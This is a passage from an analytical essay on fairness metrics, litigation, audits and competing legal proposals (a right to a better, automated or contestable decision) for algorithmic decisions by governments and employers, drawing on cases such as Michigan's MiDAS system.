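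false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who have the outcome, such as reoffending. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags.

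The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the system correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people by mistake. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the number of people without the outcome, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000, the system misses 30% of the people with the outcome and is right about 70% of the people it flags:

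| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 175 |
| Mistaken flags | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged people who have the outcome (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 out of 500, or 30% | 75 out of 750, or 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone in group A who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to get one. The agency could lower that chance to 10% by flagging fewer members of group A. But if it kept the flags 70% reliable, it would catch only about 117 of the group's 500 reoffenders and miss 77% of them, compared with 30% in group B. As long as p differs between the groups, a system that sometimes flags people by mistake can equalize all three measures only if it catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar conflict for calibrated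 risk scores in 2016.

The formula applies to people as well as machines. Officials who were right about 70% of the people they flagged and missed 30% of those with the outcome would also have false positive rates of 30% and 10% for the two groups. A right to a human decision would not resolve the conflict and would probably make it harder to see, because few agencies calculate these rates for their officials.

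A law that required equality in every sense would therefore prohibit almost any system, human or automated, so lawmakers have to choose which kind to require. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argues against relying on false positive rates and would ask whether a tool burdens a racial minority on balance. For bail, that could mean comparing the harm to minority defendants jailed unnecessarily with the benefit to minority neighborhoods of the crimes prevented. This is closer to what most people care about than a false positive rate is. But a man jailed unnecessarily may get none of the benefit, and a court would have to put a value on both the harm and the benefit.

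Closing the gap may also be unlawful in the United States. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a university's admissions formula that automatically gave extra points to applicants from certain minorities. A program with a different cutoff for each race would probably face the same objection.

### How could anyone prove that a system is bad?

One wrong decision does not show that a system is badly calibrated, because even an excellent system makes mistakes. Suppose a program gives people a 30% risk of default when 40% of them actually default. Among ten such people, four would typically default instead of the expected three, a difference that could easily be chance. Forty defaults among 100 people would be good evidence of bad calibration, since that many or more would occur only about 2% of the time if the program were calibrated. But an applicant can't make this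 comparison, because she has only her own record and the agency holds the others.

American courts mostly enforce constitutional rights through individual cases, but the problems with machine learning come from design choices that affect everyone. Huq's companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, therefore recommends combining regulation before a system is in use with lawsuits on behalf of whole groups afterward.

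*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) finds that AI makes it both easier and harder to combine many people's claims in one lawsuit. When one algorithm replaces many decision-makers, a single fault can harm everyone, which makes their claims easier to combine. But AI also treats people in highly personalized ways, so a defendant can argue that their claims have too little in common.

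The workers whom MiDAS accused brought a class action in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. A group lawsuit can therefore succeed against a faulty system, but these workers waited seven years for a settlement.

Such lawsuits also need reliable figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* (2025) describes a Minnesota case against a health insurer that allegedly used an AI model with a 90% error rate to deny elderly patients care. In their complaint, the patients use 90% to mean the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and they estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

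Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, studied 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among those resolved, people who had obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. A settlement of at least $50,000 counted as a win. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach the courts, and does not claim that access to evidence caused the wins.

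The way Stewart sorted the cases may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, he counted plaintiffs as having partial access to evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if they had only a general complaint. But a plaintiff with a specific claim probably has a stronger case anyway.

An agency could produce better evidence before anyone sues. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) would require agencies to set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide by hand. The agency could run its program on the same cases and have experienced judges examine those where the program and the people disagreed.

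Suppose an agency that receives 100,000 claims a year sets aside 1,000 for both examiners and the program to decide. At $730 each, the earlier estimate for an American disability examiner's decision, the examiners' decisions would cost $730,000. If the program and the examiners disagreed about 150 claims, hearings at $2,400 each would add $360,000. The whole comparison would cost about $11 per claim received and would show whether the program or the examiners made more mistakes. It would miss mistakes that both made, and it would not settle questions on which informed people disagree. But it would keep some officials in practice, which partly addresses the worry that people will lose the skill to check machines.

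### Who pays for the audit?

Individuals can rarely afford to investigate a system. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argues that the *Mathews* test is poorly suited to comparing the high fixed cost of working out a program's logic with the cumulative benefit of correcting many decisions. Suppose experts charge $1 million to examine a program and find a fault that has cost 2,000 people $5,000 each. No claimant would pay $1 million to recover $5,000, but the group has lost $10 million.

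The organization that uses the program can more easily pay for an audit, but it has little reason to look hard for faults. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish the results of a yearly independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders could not tell, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors and billing the organization.

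### A better decision, or an automated one

In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese interprets Huq's argument as support for a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Agencies would have to design automated systems carefully, test them before use and audit them repeatedly. A Michigan worker could use this right to demand that officials take over from MiDAS, and an asylum seeker could use it to challenge a court where the outcome depends on which judge hears the case.

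A better method is nearly always conceivable, and a method can be better in one way and worse in another, so a court could more easily enforce a narrower rule that an agency may not replace its current method with one that makes worse mistakes. Since the agency has the data, it would have to prove before switching that the new method's mistakes are no worse.

Coglianese expects that people may eventually call for a right to machine decisions. Lobel already calls for one, along with the duty to automate mentioned earlier. She would compare people and machines on how well they perform, how many people they can serve, how easy they are to explain, how easy their failures are to trace, how much they could improve and who is liable for harm. The list is sensible, but much of her evidence doesn't concern automated decisions about people.

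Her fullest example is driverless cars. She cites a US government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but according to the report behind it, the figure identifies the last failure before a crash and not necessarily its cause. Even if driverless cars are much safer, the example may not carry over to decisions about who deserves a job or a second chance, because people disagree about those, whereas almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad. She also points to aviation rules that let aircraft fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they use autopilot. This is a good example of required automation, but pilots stay in the cockpit and can take over.

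Lobel also mentions a bank's program that reads loan agreements in seconds, work that took lawyers 360,000 hours a year. But the seconds are for one agreement and the hours are for a year's worth of them, and reading an agreement is different from deciding whether to lend. In another example, Amit Haim's research found that tools that help caseworkers investigate child abuse improved their work and made invasive investigations less likely. That is a reason to give caseworkers the tools rather than to remove the caseworkers.

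Lobel's argument is stronger for automatic record clearance, because the law defines who is eligible and hardly anyone would object. A duty to automate is easiest to defend for decisions like this. The bail research gives some support for going further, but the gains in New York came from a simulation, and she would sometimes forbid people to correct the machine.

An individual right to automation would also need a limit: people would have to choose between an official and a program before they saw either result. If they could get both decisions and keep the one they preferred, many more invalid claims would succeed. Suppose officials wrongly grant 20% of invalid claims and the program wrongly grants 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 28% of invalid claims would be granted by at least one of them.

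Lobel opposes a general right to know when AI has made a decision, partly because disclosure can make people distrust systems that work well. But people who do not know that a program refused their request cannot ask whether the program works.

### A right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge automated decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or a broad standard, and by whether it focuses on procedure or also gives people substantive rights.

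The GDPR entitles people to contest certain automated decisions but specifies little about how, or about when they should win. American law on credit card disputes is more precise. A customer has 60 days to report a billing error, the bank must resolve the complaint within two billing cycles, and she does not have to pay the disputed amount while she waits. Nothing in that procedure requires a person to investigate her complaint, so the law can give people a right to contest a decision without giving them a right to a human one.

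A similar rule could have protected many workers in Michigan. If the state had been required to prove fraud to a tribunal before collecting, a worker who never saw the questionnaire would not have lost her wages. The delay would have cost the state some money in cases of real fraud, but not much, because MiDAS was wrong so often.

Some challenges will still need human judgment. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a disability benefit based on "medical necessity". The software may use only a fixed list of factors, but an applicant should be able to present others that matter under the law. Unless other software can reliably assess unfamiliar facts, this part of the right to contest usually means human review.

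Stewart would also give people a right to rerun their own cases with different facts, as the tester did in the earlier loan example. One job applicant did this without such a right. After iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected her, she sent the same application with a later date of birth and received an interview. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued, and the company settled for $365,000.

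Under Stewart's proposal, the company could keep the program's inner workings secret, and licensed representatives would run the tests in high-risk areas. That restriction would make it harder for someone planning benefit fraud to learn how to avoid detection.

### Humans before, after and above the loop

A right to contest helps only after someone has received a decision and objected to it. Green wants to stop bad systems earlier, through what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify both the system and any human oversight of it. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval.

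MiDAS would probably have failed at the first stage, since nobody could have produced good evidence for it. The second stage is less reliable because people accused of benefit fraud are few and often unpopular, and voters may approve a harsh system that will never affect them. Green also requires the agency to justify an algorithm before using it, so officials who make more mistakes than the algorithm can keep deciding cases while the agency gathers evidence. That is reasonable if existing officials are tolerably good, but much less so if they resemble the Miami asylum judges.

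In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2025) objects to covering consumer finance, health care and employment with one general ban, as Article 22 does. Adams-Prassl would instead involve people at different points. Before the loop, the people affected would help shape the system. After the loop, they could challenge its decisions, and above the loop, someone would regularly review its overall effects. Only a few decisions would always need a human in the loop.

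Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, applies this to employers:

- **Before the loop:** Employers would have to consult workers' representatives before buying, setting up or changing a system.
- **In the loop:** Software could never dismiss anyone without meaningful human involvement.
- **After the loop:** Workers could get written reasons, discuss them with a competent person, obtain a human review and have a mistaken or unlawful decision corrected.
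- **Above the loop:** Employers would assess the effects of their systems every year and publish the results, except for confidential details.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues chose dismissal for the ban because it is unusually harmful and because employment law already has to identify when it happens. They also feared that if the law required a person to make too many decisions, people would just approve what the software proposed. EU law already has a similar rule for app-based work. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker or close the worker's account.

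This proposal therefore keeps a right to human review, and bans automation for one kind of decision. It avoids some of the failures of review because the reviewer checks the stated facts and reasons for mistakes instead of making a new prediction about how well someone will work. But a reviewer may still be slow to admit that the employer's software was wrong.

Workers' representatives could also sue on behalf of a group. An employer may find it cheaper to settle with the few people who complain than to repair the system, and a group claim makes that harder. Benefit claimants and loan applicants usually have no comparable representatives. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* would treat affected groups as having rights of their own, including versions of a right to contest AI systems. A legislature would have to decide who could represent such groups, for example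 everyone a benefits office has refused.

### What the wronged person receives

The table compares the six proposals as they would apply to a person with a complaint. Several leave details open.

| Proposal | Who can act | What someone must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated decision (Huq) | Regulators and groups of affected people | Flawed data, poor performance or a breach of due process, privacy or equality | A better system; in a group lawsuit, perhaps money |
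| Better decision (Coglianese) | Not specified | That another method, human or machine, would do better | Testing, audits and a change of method |
| Automated decision (Lobel) | People who want automation; lawmakers can also require it | That automation outperforms people | Automation, sometimes with no human override |
| Right to contest (Kaminski and Urban) | The person affected | Depends on the law's design | A fresh look at the decision |
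| Institutional oversight (Green) | The public | The agency must show that the system and any human oversight are justified | No use without approval |
| Humans around the loop (Adams-Prassl) | Workers and their representatives | A mistaken or unlawful fact or reason | Correction of the decision |

A worker falsely accused of fraud would have gained most if Green's test had kept MiDAS out of use. But if the agency had convinced the public to accept the system, Green's proposal alone would have given her no remedy. The right Huq proposes might have repaired the system for future claimants while she waited years for her share of a settlement. A right to contest or correct the decision could have cleared her name much sooner, if she knew about the accusation.

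A system that meets both Huq's standard and Coglianese's can still end a person's benefits by mistake. It would not have violated her rights under either standard, so she needs a separate right to correction. That right might require a human decision, or only that someone fix her record and run the program again.

Correction should also reach people who never complained. After a successful appeal, the law could require agencies to look for similar cases and repay the money. In Michigan, this could have helped workers who never opened the questionnaire.
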